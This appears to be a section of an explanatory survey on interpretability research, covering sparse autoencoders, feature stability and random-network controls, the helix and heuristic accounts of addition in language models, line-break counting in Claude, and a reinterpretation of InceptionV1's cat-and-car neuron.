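Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. For each activation vector x, an encoder computes how strongly every dictionary entry is present:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

W is a matrix of learned weights, and b and c are learned offsets. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the dictionary's directions d₁, d₂ and so on, which all have length 1:

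x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, with a weight set by λ. The dictionary can be much larger than the layer (Bricken and colleagues used from 512 to 131,072 entries), and many different sums would then rebuild x equally well. The penalty favours sums with few active features. The TopK SAE, a popular later variant, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths.

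A transcoder has the same design as an SAE but is trained to predict the vector that leaves an MLP layer from the vector that enters it. Its features therefore approximate a step of the network's computation, whereas an SAE's features describe the network's state at one point. A researcher can replace the layer with the transcoder and trace a circuit through it, as Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues did with GPT-2 in 2024.

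### What the first dictionaries found

One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' transformer responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Many of the SAE's features are far more specific. One feature in the 4,096-entry dictionary they studied most closely responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens that activate this feature and 98% of those that activate it strongly.

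The Arabic feature doesn't correspond to any single neuron. Its direction draws noticeably on 27 neurons, and the neuron that correlates best with it responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Subtracting the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The researchers also trained an SAE on a second transformer, trained from a different random seed, and found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first.

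In a broader comparison, the language model Claude used short descriptions of features and neurons to predict which next tokens each one makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where chance is 50%. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced the real activations, the transformer kept 79% of the benefit it gets from its MLP layer, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary. These results supported the artifact view, since the same activations became much easier to read when described by features instead of neurons.

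Bricken and colleagues had first tried to train a tidier network by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time. That removed superposition, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. To see why, suppose a model has one on-off neuron, and four equally common contexts A, B, C and D each lead to a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the token after A with certainty, but in the other contexts it has to split its probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would make a language model's neurons fully monosemantic. This counts against one hope behind the training view, though a neuron that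 fires for "A or B" can still be described briefly.

### Short for one input, long for the whole

Whether an SAE gives a shorter description of an activation vector depends on what one counts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, where each activation vector has 2,304 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a vector takes 36,864 bits. If 160 features are active, each needs 17 bits to name it and 16 to give its strength, for a total of 5,280 bits. That is seven times shorter, but the reconstruction explains only about 85% of the variation in the activations, and an analyst who accepts that much error could also shorten the original vector by rounding its numbers more coarsely.

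SAEs for the whole network would be larger than the network itself. This one SAE's encoder and decoder contain about 340 million numbers, so SAEs of that size for all 26 layers would contain 8.8 billion, while the model has fewer than 3 billion weights. The SAEs also describe only the activations, so an analyst would still need the weights to work out how one layer's features produce the next layer's. SAEs this large can't refute the view that a whole network's messiness is irreducible. At best, they can show that each input has a fairly short description, given a very long dictionary.

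Bricken and colleagues looked for a measure that would select the dictionary with the lowest total information, but the measure didn't track how interpretable the features seemed. Dictionaries with hundreds of active features per token and a low error sometimes scored better than sparser ones that people found easier to read.

### The error that stays

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2024 that an SAE's reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, but levels off above zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested how much of this error a single matrix could predict from the original activations, using about 247,000 activation vectors and published SAEs for three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B).

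The matrix predicted between 15 and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the SAE. This linear part probably includes features that the dictionary has not learned yet, and it shrinks as dictionaries grow. But the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the two Gemma models while the dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude at the same sparsity. In some other layers it fell a little.

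Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each part separately. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Adding the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction improved the model's next-token predictions about as much as its size would suggest. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best few entries in the same dictionary cut the total unexplained variation by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.

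If the messiness is irreducible, we should expect a remainder like this, which no dictionary size removes. But these SAEs all describe activations as sums of a few directions, and many simple structures don't have that form. A circle can be defined in one line, but an SAE has to cover it with many short segments, and some number representations in language models are curved. A signal that is always present along a few directions would also be simple to describe but hard for an SAE to learn, so Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small non-sparse channel to SAEs. They could also predict between 4 and 14% of the nonlinear error from SAE features of the components just before the layer, so the error isn't pure noise. The constant remainder is therefore good evidence that larger SAEs won't explain everything in the activations, but it is only weak evidence that other methods will fail too.

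### Splitting and combining

As a dictionary grows, its features split. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The 4,096-entry dictionary had three: one responded most to letters, one to digits and one to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They conjectured that there is an ideal list of features, which a small dictionary summarises. If so, the choice of dictionary size would matter little.

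In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. Using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, they added features from larger dictionaries to smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding features like these tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was missing information and not just representing it more coarsely.

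Large dictionaries have a different fault, which is that they can combine concepts the network keeps separate. Suppose a network represents ten colours and ten shapes separately. A dictionary with 20 entries can describe every object using two active features. A dictionary with an entry for each combination, such as "blue square", has 100 entries but needs only one active feature per object. The SAE's training loss penalises active features but not dictionary entries, so it is lower for the larger dictionary.

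To see how common this is, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary, as if they were activations. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries, used about four per direction, and explained 55% of the variation among the directions. Its entries resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. The direction for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given five candidate features, GPT-4o mini matched a breakdown to the right one 73% of the time.

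Incompleteness and unwanted combinations are both failures of the tool. The second suggests that the size of a large dictionary overstates the complexity of the activations, because the dictionary can be partly compressed. Neither rules out a canonical set of units, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether one exists.

### Same data, different seed

If SAEs discovered a network's own parts, two training runs should find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two SAEs, each with 32,768 features, trained on the same MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose matched each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a pair as shared if its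 directions were within about 46 degrees of each other in both the encoder and the decoder.

Separate training runs on the same Pythia layer produced SAEs that shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had good explanations, so any single run misses features a person would find meaningful. Larger dictionaries overlapped less. The older type of SAE, which is trained with a penalty on active features, overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

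Much of this disagreement is harmless. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less often, so the team removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones, but this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

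The unstable features also occupied nearly the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues explain this with artificial data that had 80 unrelated features and 20 more that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed. Each feature they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many sets of directions describe a plane equally well. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way, but where one does, the runs find the same plane and differ only in the directions they use to describe it. Such instability doesn't support the view that the messiness is irreducible, but it does mean that an analyst shouldn't treat one SAE's list of features as the network's list of parts.

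There is little theory about when an SAE should find the true features, even if they exist. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* describes the question as poorly understood and suggests that the usual encoder may be too simple. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites a proof that SAEs recover extremely sparse features if no two feature directions have a positive dot product. This condition is demanding because at most 2n directions in n dimensions can meet it. Even the pentagon of five features in two dimensions fails, because neighbouring directions have positive dot products.

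Korznikov and colleagues tested whether SAEs recover known features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the right dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variation. But three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the TopK SAE found 43%. Most of the SAEs missed a short, exact description that existed by construction. An SAE's failure to find tidy features in a language model is therefore poor evidence that there are none.

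### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they replaced every weight with noise of the same average and spread as in the trained model. In a second they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, and in a third they used the model as it was before training. For 100 features per SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of the feature from example texts, then tried to use it to recognise where the feature was active.

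In many settings, especially in the larger models, the random transformers scored about as well as the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word was represented differently every time. The explanations then did little better than chance.

The likely reason is that text is already sparse before a network processes it. Suppose the embeddings are sums of a few features, x = Dz, where z lists the features' strengths and D holds their directions. A random matrix W turns x into Wx = (WD)z, which is a sum of the same few features along new directions. An SAE can find these features even though the network has only multiplied its input by a random matrix. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers make their inputs sparser.

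However, the features became more abstract in later layers only in trained transformers. In random ones, they mostly responded to one or a few tokens. Bricken and colleagues had also found many single-token features when they shuffled the weights of their own transformer, along with others they couldn't make sense of. Gerasimov and colleagues found that in a random GPT-2, most features no longer recurred from seed to seed. So trained networks contain structure that random ones lack, but the standard interpretability score often doesn't reflect it.

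Korznikov and colleagues reversed the experiment by putting the randomness into the SAE. When they kept each dictionary direction within 37 degrees of its random starting point, the interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a normal SAE. This is less damning than it sounds, because random directions in 2,304 dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so 37 degrees leaves a lot of room to learn. With completely fixed directions, explained variation fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and scores on a test of editing facts in the model fell from above 0.7 to around 0.6. But on a test of picking out single concepts, such as sentiment, the fixed random dictionary matched the trained one at 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

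Both controls weaken the evidence from SAEs for the artifact view, since a dictionary can look tidy without describing anything the network learned. They don't strengthen the irreducible view, because they test how researchers score dictionaries, not how complicated the trained network is.

### Features of the activations or of the model

Lucius Bushnaq and Bilal Chughtai of Apollo Research argued in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) that these troubles have a common source. A method that uses only one layer's activations finds whatever best explains those activations. An analyst wants the units the network computes with, meaning those that make the path from input to output as simple as possible. These can differ from what the method finds in several ways.

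- Activations contain patterns in the data that the network never uses. If all inputs (x, y) happen to lie on a complicated curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated, an SAE will spend its features on the curve.
- A network may divide up the same data differently. An SAE might cover a curve with 500 features where later layers distinguish only 100 directions, with finer detail in the places that matter to them.
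- Later layers may read colour and shape separately while the SAE finds "blue square". In the activations alone, nothing settles which description matches the computation.
- Computing something creates by-products. If ten ReLU neurons together approximate x², only one direction in their ten-dimensional space matters afterwards, namely the weighted sum that gives x². The other nine are scaffolding, but an SAE can't tell them apart from the result.

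The neurons that jointly approximate an integral in the modular addition networks are the same kind of scaffolding. An analyst who explained each neuron separately would describe a short computation at much greater length than it needs. If such scaffolding is common in language models, a messy dictionary may be poor evidence of how messy the network is.

Some commenters replied that experiments can separate the two kinds of feature, because if changing a feature changes the output in the expected way, the network uses it. Bricken and colleagues had similarly argued that sensible effects on the output couldn't have come from the data alone, since their SAE was trained without information about what later parts of the model did with the activations. Bushnaq and Chughtai accept this as some evidence, but point out that a direction close to the real one would also pass the test.

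Another commenter thought that finding "red square" instead of "red" and "square" does little harm, because the effects of "red square" and "red circle" together give the effect of "red", and an analyst would still know which concepts are present. The authors replied that the same defence could be made for neurons, which represent the activations perfectly and from which anyone can in principle recover the right units by studying what later layers do. But the purpose of a decomposition is to recover those units. This reply is fair if the goal is a short account of the computation, but the commenter is right if the goal is only to know whether a model represents a concept.

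Transcoders use more information, because they have to predict what a layer does. Yet if the layer only rotates the curve in the first example, a transcoder will still break the curve into segments, as one commenter noted and the authors agreed. They also conceded that their argument is not a proof, which is why the title includes "may". They proposed splitting up the weights directly, since the weights contain everything the network does and none of the patterns it ignores. A commenter objected that the weights alone don't show what a network's concepts refer to. The same weights could be safe on one kind of input and dangerous on another, so an analyst who starts from the weights still needs data to work out what the parts mean.

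## Counting and adding in language models: many heuristics or one curve

Bushnaq and Chughtai's example of a curve that an SAE breaks into hundreds of segments was hypothetical, but language models contain real ones. Researchers have described how models do two tasks, adding small numbers and ending a line of text at the right width, both as a long list of special cases and as movement along a curve. If both descriptions fit the same weights, the list is longer than it needs to be, as the artifact view predicts.

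### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four language models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B) complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Its main method is activation patching, which copies the activation of one part of the model from a run on one prompt into a run on another to measure how much the answer changes.

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer. With everything outside this circuit replaced by average activations, the circuit reproduced 96% of the full model's performance on prompts that the full model gets right, measured by the score of the correct answer.

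About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these MLP layers were enough. Each neuron fires for some numerical pattern. One in layer 24 fires for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others fire when the first number is even, and pass this information to later layers without favouring particular answers. For 226 − 68, many neurons each add a little to the score of 158, and together they raise it above the alternatives, though no single neuron works out the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", or a collection of unrelated rules of thumb.

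To check how much of the circuit this covers, they listed the types of pattern they had seen in neurons, then tested each neuron against each type. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator, 91% matched at least one type. Removing all neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts that fit the pattern, and usually by less on other prompts.

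Taken at face value, this counts against the artifact view. Addition has a very short rule, yet the model seems to use thousands of small ones, and about 45% of the important neurons for each operator matter only for that operator. In Pythia-6.9B, which has public training checkpoints, heuristics were already the main mechanism at the first checkpoint that did arithmetic well. With further training, some early heuristics lost their importance and the model gradually settled on its final set, but there was no sign of a general algorithm like the one that took over in the modular addition networks.

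However, the researchers chose the pattern types themselves, and they acknowledge that a different set of abstractions might suit the model better. A list of patterns also doesn't explain why the neurons respond to these patterns and not others.

### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent numbers, using all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In each model, they could approximate the activation for a number a with nine functions: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each sine and cosine pair traces a circle, and a traces a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, and in this representation four circles share one line.

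They tested the fit by patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with the one the helix formula gives for the right number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21 with the helix, 8.34 with the real activation, and 6.13 with a standard statistical compression to nine dimensions, the same number the helix uses. The helix therefore kept 86% of the real activation's effect. But it did worse than the compression on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, which suggests that the model's representation of numbers has structure the helix misses.

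GPT-J then appears to add in roughly the same way as the networks in the modular addition section. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 convert that into scores for possible answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 1% of the model's neurons (4,587) were enough to get 80% of the prompts right. They approximated the input to each of these neurons as a sum of straight lines and waves in a, b and a + b. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas preserved about 75% of the performance.

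Each formula has 27 fitted numbers, while each neuron has 4,096 incoming weights. For all 4,587 neurons, that is 124,000 numbers instead of 18.8 million. This comparison overstates the reduction, because the formulas describe only how the neurons respond to sums of two small numbers, while the weights also have to handle every other kind of text. The formulas still put an upper bound on the complexity of this part of the addition, though they lose a quarter of the performance.

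Like Nanda and colleagues with their much smaller network, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs combine two helices into one, and this is the largest gap in their account. The evidence for the a + b helix was also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which they think probably uses a modified algorithm.

A model could in principle add along a straight line, which would be simpler to describe. A line fits GPT-J's representations of numbers very well (R² = 0.997), yet when Kantamneni and Tegmark added along it, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80%. Neighbouring numbers are so close together on the line that tiny errors give the wrong number, whereas the circles with short periods keep neighbours apart.

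### Rough size and last digit

Also in 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a transcoder whose features can write to several later layers, and mapped which features raised or lowered which others on this prompt. They found two main parallel paths. One estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gives a number near 92. The other adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a sum ending in 5 and so narrows the answer to 95.

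The paths can come apart. When the researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, Claude answered 98. The rough size stayed about right, and the last digit changed to what 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, where the same logic would predict 92, so the match isn't perfect. (When asked how it had found 95, Claude described the method taught in school, with a carried 1.)

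Between the input features and the features for the sum lie what the researchers call lookup-table features, such as one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". The model can't easily do without them. Suppose a feature receives g(a) from the first number and h(b) from the second, and fires when the total is positive. Whatever g and h are,

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)].

If the feature fires for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right is positive too. The feature must then also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, and neither sum is 5. So no feature of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. At least some of the special cases therefore come from the kind of unit the model computes with, and don't show that its overall method is a collection of exceptions.

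The same lookup-table feature was also active outside arithmetic prompts. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995, because the journal's volume number plus 1959 gives the year. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. One mechanism used in many settings has a shorter description than a separate rule for each. Still, the evidence comes from interventions on selected examples, and the researchers did not measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams reproduce. The transcoder's reconstructions had an error of about 22%.

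### Where the accounts meet

These accounts have a lot in common. A neuron that fires for sums ending in 5 follows a wave with period 10, and one that fires for even sums follows a wave with period 2. A neuron that fires for a broad range of sums can follow one hump of a much slower wave. Claude's last-digit path then corresponds to the short periods of the helix, and its rough-size path to the long periods and the line. The match is incomplete because Claude also has features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 95, and these features have no simple description as waves.

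Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, connect the two levels directly in Llama-3.1-8B. They found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, that do most of the adding. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into six groups, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period.

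Each of these neurons looks like a heuristic on its own. Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron multiplies two separate readings of its input. On questions about the time of day, one reading of a neuron with period 5 responds to starting hours divisible by five, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves remainder 1 after division by five. But each neuron's output is also an arrow in the plane of its circle, and the arrow is longer when the neuron fires more strongly. Within a group, the arrows add up to one that points at the angle for the sum. For 18 + 4, the arrows with period 10 together point at 2, and those with period 2 point at "even". When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours.

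In this layer, the heuristics and the circles are therefore two descriptions of one mechanism. Like the rectangles in the integral that Yip and colleagues found, each neuron looks arbitrary until it is added to the others. This favours the artifact view, although the better units here are groups of ordinary neurons rather than entries in a new dictionary.

The result is limited to one layer of one model. To steer the model by moving activations around the circles, Feucht and colleagues had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, so later layers probably use other information as well. On plain addition, both readings of every neuron depend on both numbers, which makes it harder to tell how the neuron combines them. Nobody has given a comparable geometric account of how these models multiply or divide, so the bag of heuristics may still be the best available description of those operations.

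Feucht and colleagues also found that a circle of months is easy to see in Llama's activations, but the model doesn't use it for the sum. To find "six months after August", Llama adds 6 and 8 with its ordinary addition neurons, gets 14, and only then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from questions about months into plain addition prompts, the model output the sum, or the sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month. The circle of months is present at the word "August", but a circle for the answer appears only several layers after the addition. An analyst who looked only at the activations could easily have concluded that the model finds the answer by rotating the circle.

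### What the errors say about the geometry

A good description of how a model adds should also explain its wrong answers. When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Missed carries don't seem to explain the answers that are 10 too low, because those answers would then be especially common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that they were not.

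The helix suggests another reason. Suppose each of the four circles gives a candidate answer a score equal to the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the right answer on that circle, and that the four scores count equally.

| Distance from the right answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
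| 5 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

A number that is off by 10 matches the right answer exactly on three of the circles and almost matches it on the fourth, so it is much easier to mistake for the right answer than the numbers immediately next to it are. The real model doesn't weight the circles equally, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that its final scores rise and fall with a period of 10. The scores also tend to slope downwards as the candidates get larger, which would explain why answers that are too low outnumber ones that are too high.

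The heuristics account predicts less. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones matched more heuristic neurons on average, but the neurons' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. We can't predict from this which wrong answer the model will give.

Some errors happen after the addition. Llama often fails on questions such as "twenty months after October", which require adding 10 and 20 and then converting 30 into June. When Feucht and colleagues copied the activations from such failures into addition prompts, the model gave the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse the conversion step.

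Carrying matters again when the numbers are longer. *AI-rithmetic* (February 2026) models mistakes at "close carries", the columns where a 1 only just carries over or only just fails to. It assumes that a language model gets each close carry wrong independently, with the same probability p. With 15 close carries, typical of 75-digit numbers, a p of 1% would spoil 14% of sums. This one-parameter description often fits the errors of real language models. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) reports that activations that lead to carry errors lie close to the boundary between two neighbouring digits, as we would expect if the model read a continuous quantity with some noise. Other errors scatter more widely and follow no single path.

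*Close enough?* (2026) tested that noise account on multiplying two-digit numbers in two small Qwen3.5 models, and it fitted the error rates worse than a flat line would. The geometry explains common kinds of addition error, but the remaining errors may need separate explanations.

### Keeping count along a line

Emails, source code and scanned books often have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line ends, a language model needs the number of characters already in the line, the width of the earlier lines, and the length of the next word. Its input contains none of these, only token numbers that carry no information about length.

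Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and found that by the third line the model predicted breaks in the right places with high probability. They then examined the model with a 10-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one dictionary for several layers at once.

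Ten of the features track the position in the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and another from about 45 to 65. At character 50 both are active, and their relative strengths give the position more precisely than either could alone. Features for later positions cover wider ranges, so the count is less precise towards the end of a long line.

The researchers also computed the model's average activation at each position from 1 to 150. These 150 points form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variation. The ten features point to ten places along the curve, and mixing two neighbouring features gives a point between them. Rebuilding all 150 points from the ten features gives nearly the same curve, but made of short, nearly straight pieces with slight kinks where the features are.

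A curve is a sensible compromise. Giving each position its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. Putting all positions on a straight line would take only one, but the value for the last position would have to be enormous for the model to distinguish the early ones. A curve in six dimensions can keep neighbouring positions apart while avoiding both problems. However, it has to bend back on itself, which causes some interference by making the representations of certain distant positions slightly similar.

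Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses this curve. Removing the curve's dimensions from an early layer damaged predictions of line breaks much more than other predictions. When they moved the activation elsewhere on the curve, the model broke the line as if it were at the corresponding position in the line.

### Turning one curve onto another

The model stores the line width on a similar curve, at the tokens that mark line breaks. An attention head then compares the two. A single circle is enough to show the principle. Put position i at the angle θi and width k at the angle θk, and let the head's query matrix turn the position forward by θε before the comparison. The attention score is then

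cos(θi + θε)cos(θk) + sin(θi + θε)sin(θk) = cos(θ(k − i − ε)).

The score is highest when k − i = ε, that is, when ε characters are left. This works for any line width because only the difference between k and i matters. It would not work if positions and widths were represented along a straight line, because their product would keep growing with both and have no peak at the end of the line.

The real curves have more dimensions than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that turn them in this way. The model uses several such heads with different offsets. One head responds about equally when 5 or 17 characters are left, but three together distinguish all the distances that matter. Their outputs add up to a new curve that represents the number of characters remaining.

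Later layers represent the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate cases where the next word fits from cases where it doesn't. Gurnee and colleagues derived this boundary from average activations and tested it on real text, where it separated line breaks from other tokens with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

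The character count comes from many heads, each applying a crude rule. Roughly, a head multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by four, the typical length of a token in characters, and adjusts for unusually long or short tokens. Each head covers a different part of the line. In the model's first layer, each head's output lies nearly on a straight line, and the curve appears only in the sum of the outputs. Five of these heads together predict the position with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from two layers reach 0.97. As with the addition neurons, what looks like a bag of heuristics adds up to a simple shape.

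### The complexity tax

Gurnee and colleagues regard both descriptions as true, but say the feature description carries a "complexity tax". Suppose there are ten features for position and ten for width. Describing what one head does with them requires a table of 100 interactions, and three heads require 300. Most of these entries depend only on how far apart two features lie along the curve. In the geometric description, each head turns the curve by one offset, so three offsets replace the three tables.

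A list of features loses this because it leaves out where the features are. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* gives the example of the days of the week, whose features lie on a circle in the right order. Superposition alone does not explain that order. Listing every feature's direction as numbers would supply the missing information, but it would explain no more than listing the network's weights.

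The geometric description still has to specify six directions in the residual stream, compared with ten for the feature description. Each direction is a long list of numbers, and these lists make up most of either description. The geometric description also has to specify the shape of the curve. A formula made of waves comes close, capturing at most 10% less of the variation than the best possible directions, but it misses the way the later positions crowd together. Overall, the geometric description is probably only modestly shorter, but it is much shorter in the part that explains how the pieces interact, which is the part a reader has to follow.

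Sparse dictionaries normally seem to cut a curve into pieces. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found features that each cover one stretch of a curve, both for years and for days of the week. The shape of the stretches depended on the type of SAE. In Claude, dictionaries of different sizes divided the position curve in much the same places, so the pieces were not arbitrary. But some pieces split further. For example, three features cover roughly characters 20 to 45 and differ only in the line widths they respond to most strongly.

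The features still helped find the curve. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to work without them and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They also knew in advance that a position is a number from 1 to 150, so they could average the activations and plot the result. For steps that involve meaning, such as predicting the next word, they had no such scale and relied on features alone. Nobody yet has a general method for finding the curves automatically.

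To check how common this mechanism is, Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, looked for it in open models including Llama3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Pythia-410m. They found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. They also found that automatically generated descriptions of features that track position sometimes failed, so an analyst who relied on them could miss the count altogether.

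Even in Claude, the geometry doesn't explain every error. Gurnee and colleagues inserted each of 180 character pairs into a prompt where the model had given a line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs had a moderate effect, but a few, mostly from programming, badly disrupted the prediction. One was "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break attended partly to the "@@" instead. The curve describes how the model stores and compares a count, but this error concerns where the count begins, which depends on patterns the heads learned from another kind of text. Gurnee and colleagues also leave open how the model determines a single line width when previous lines differ in length, and how it handles words made of several tokens.

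## The cat-and-car neuron and the return to single neurons

Llama's addition neurons looked like a jumble of special cases until Feucht and colleagues worked out what each one added to the total. They explained the neurons themselves, without replacing them with anything else. In October 2026, Cammarata argued far more generally in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern networks make sense as they stand, and that researchers, himself included, had misread the examples that persuaded the field otherwise.

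### Neuron 4e:55

The most famous of those examples is neuron 4e:55 of InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues presented it as a neuron that mixes unrelated things. It fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and all three appear in its feature visualizations, which are images generated to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. The usual reading, given in AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons*, was that the neuron responded to two unrelated features, because as far as anyone could tell, cats and cars shared none that would explain it. According to the textbook chapter *Features*, researchers had considered "sleekness" as a shared feature but rejected it because snakes and ferrets didn't activate the neuron.

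Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape. A cat has a pointed face, and the front of a car also comes to a point when seen at an angle. He had studied the model for thousands of hours, but Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he spotted this pattern in about five seconds. The V shape would also explain the neuron's response to unrelated pictures, such as the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds V-shaped flames and fox faces to these examples, and reports that rounded shapes push the neuron's activation in the opposite direction.

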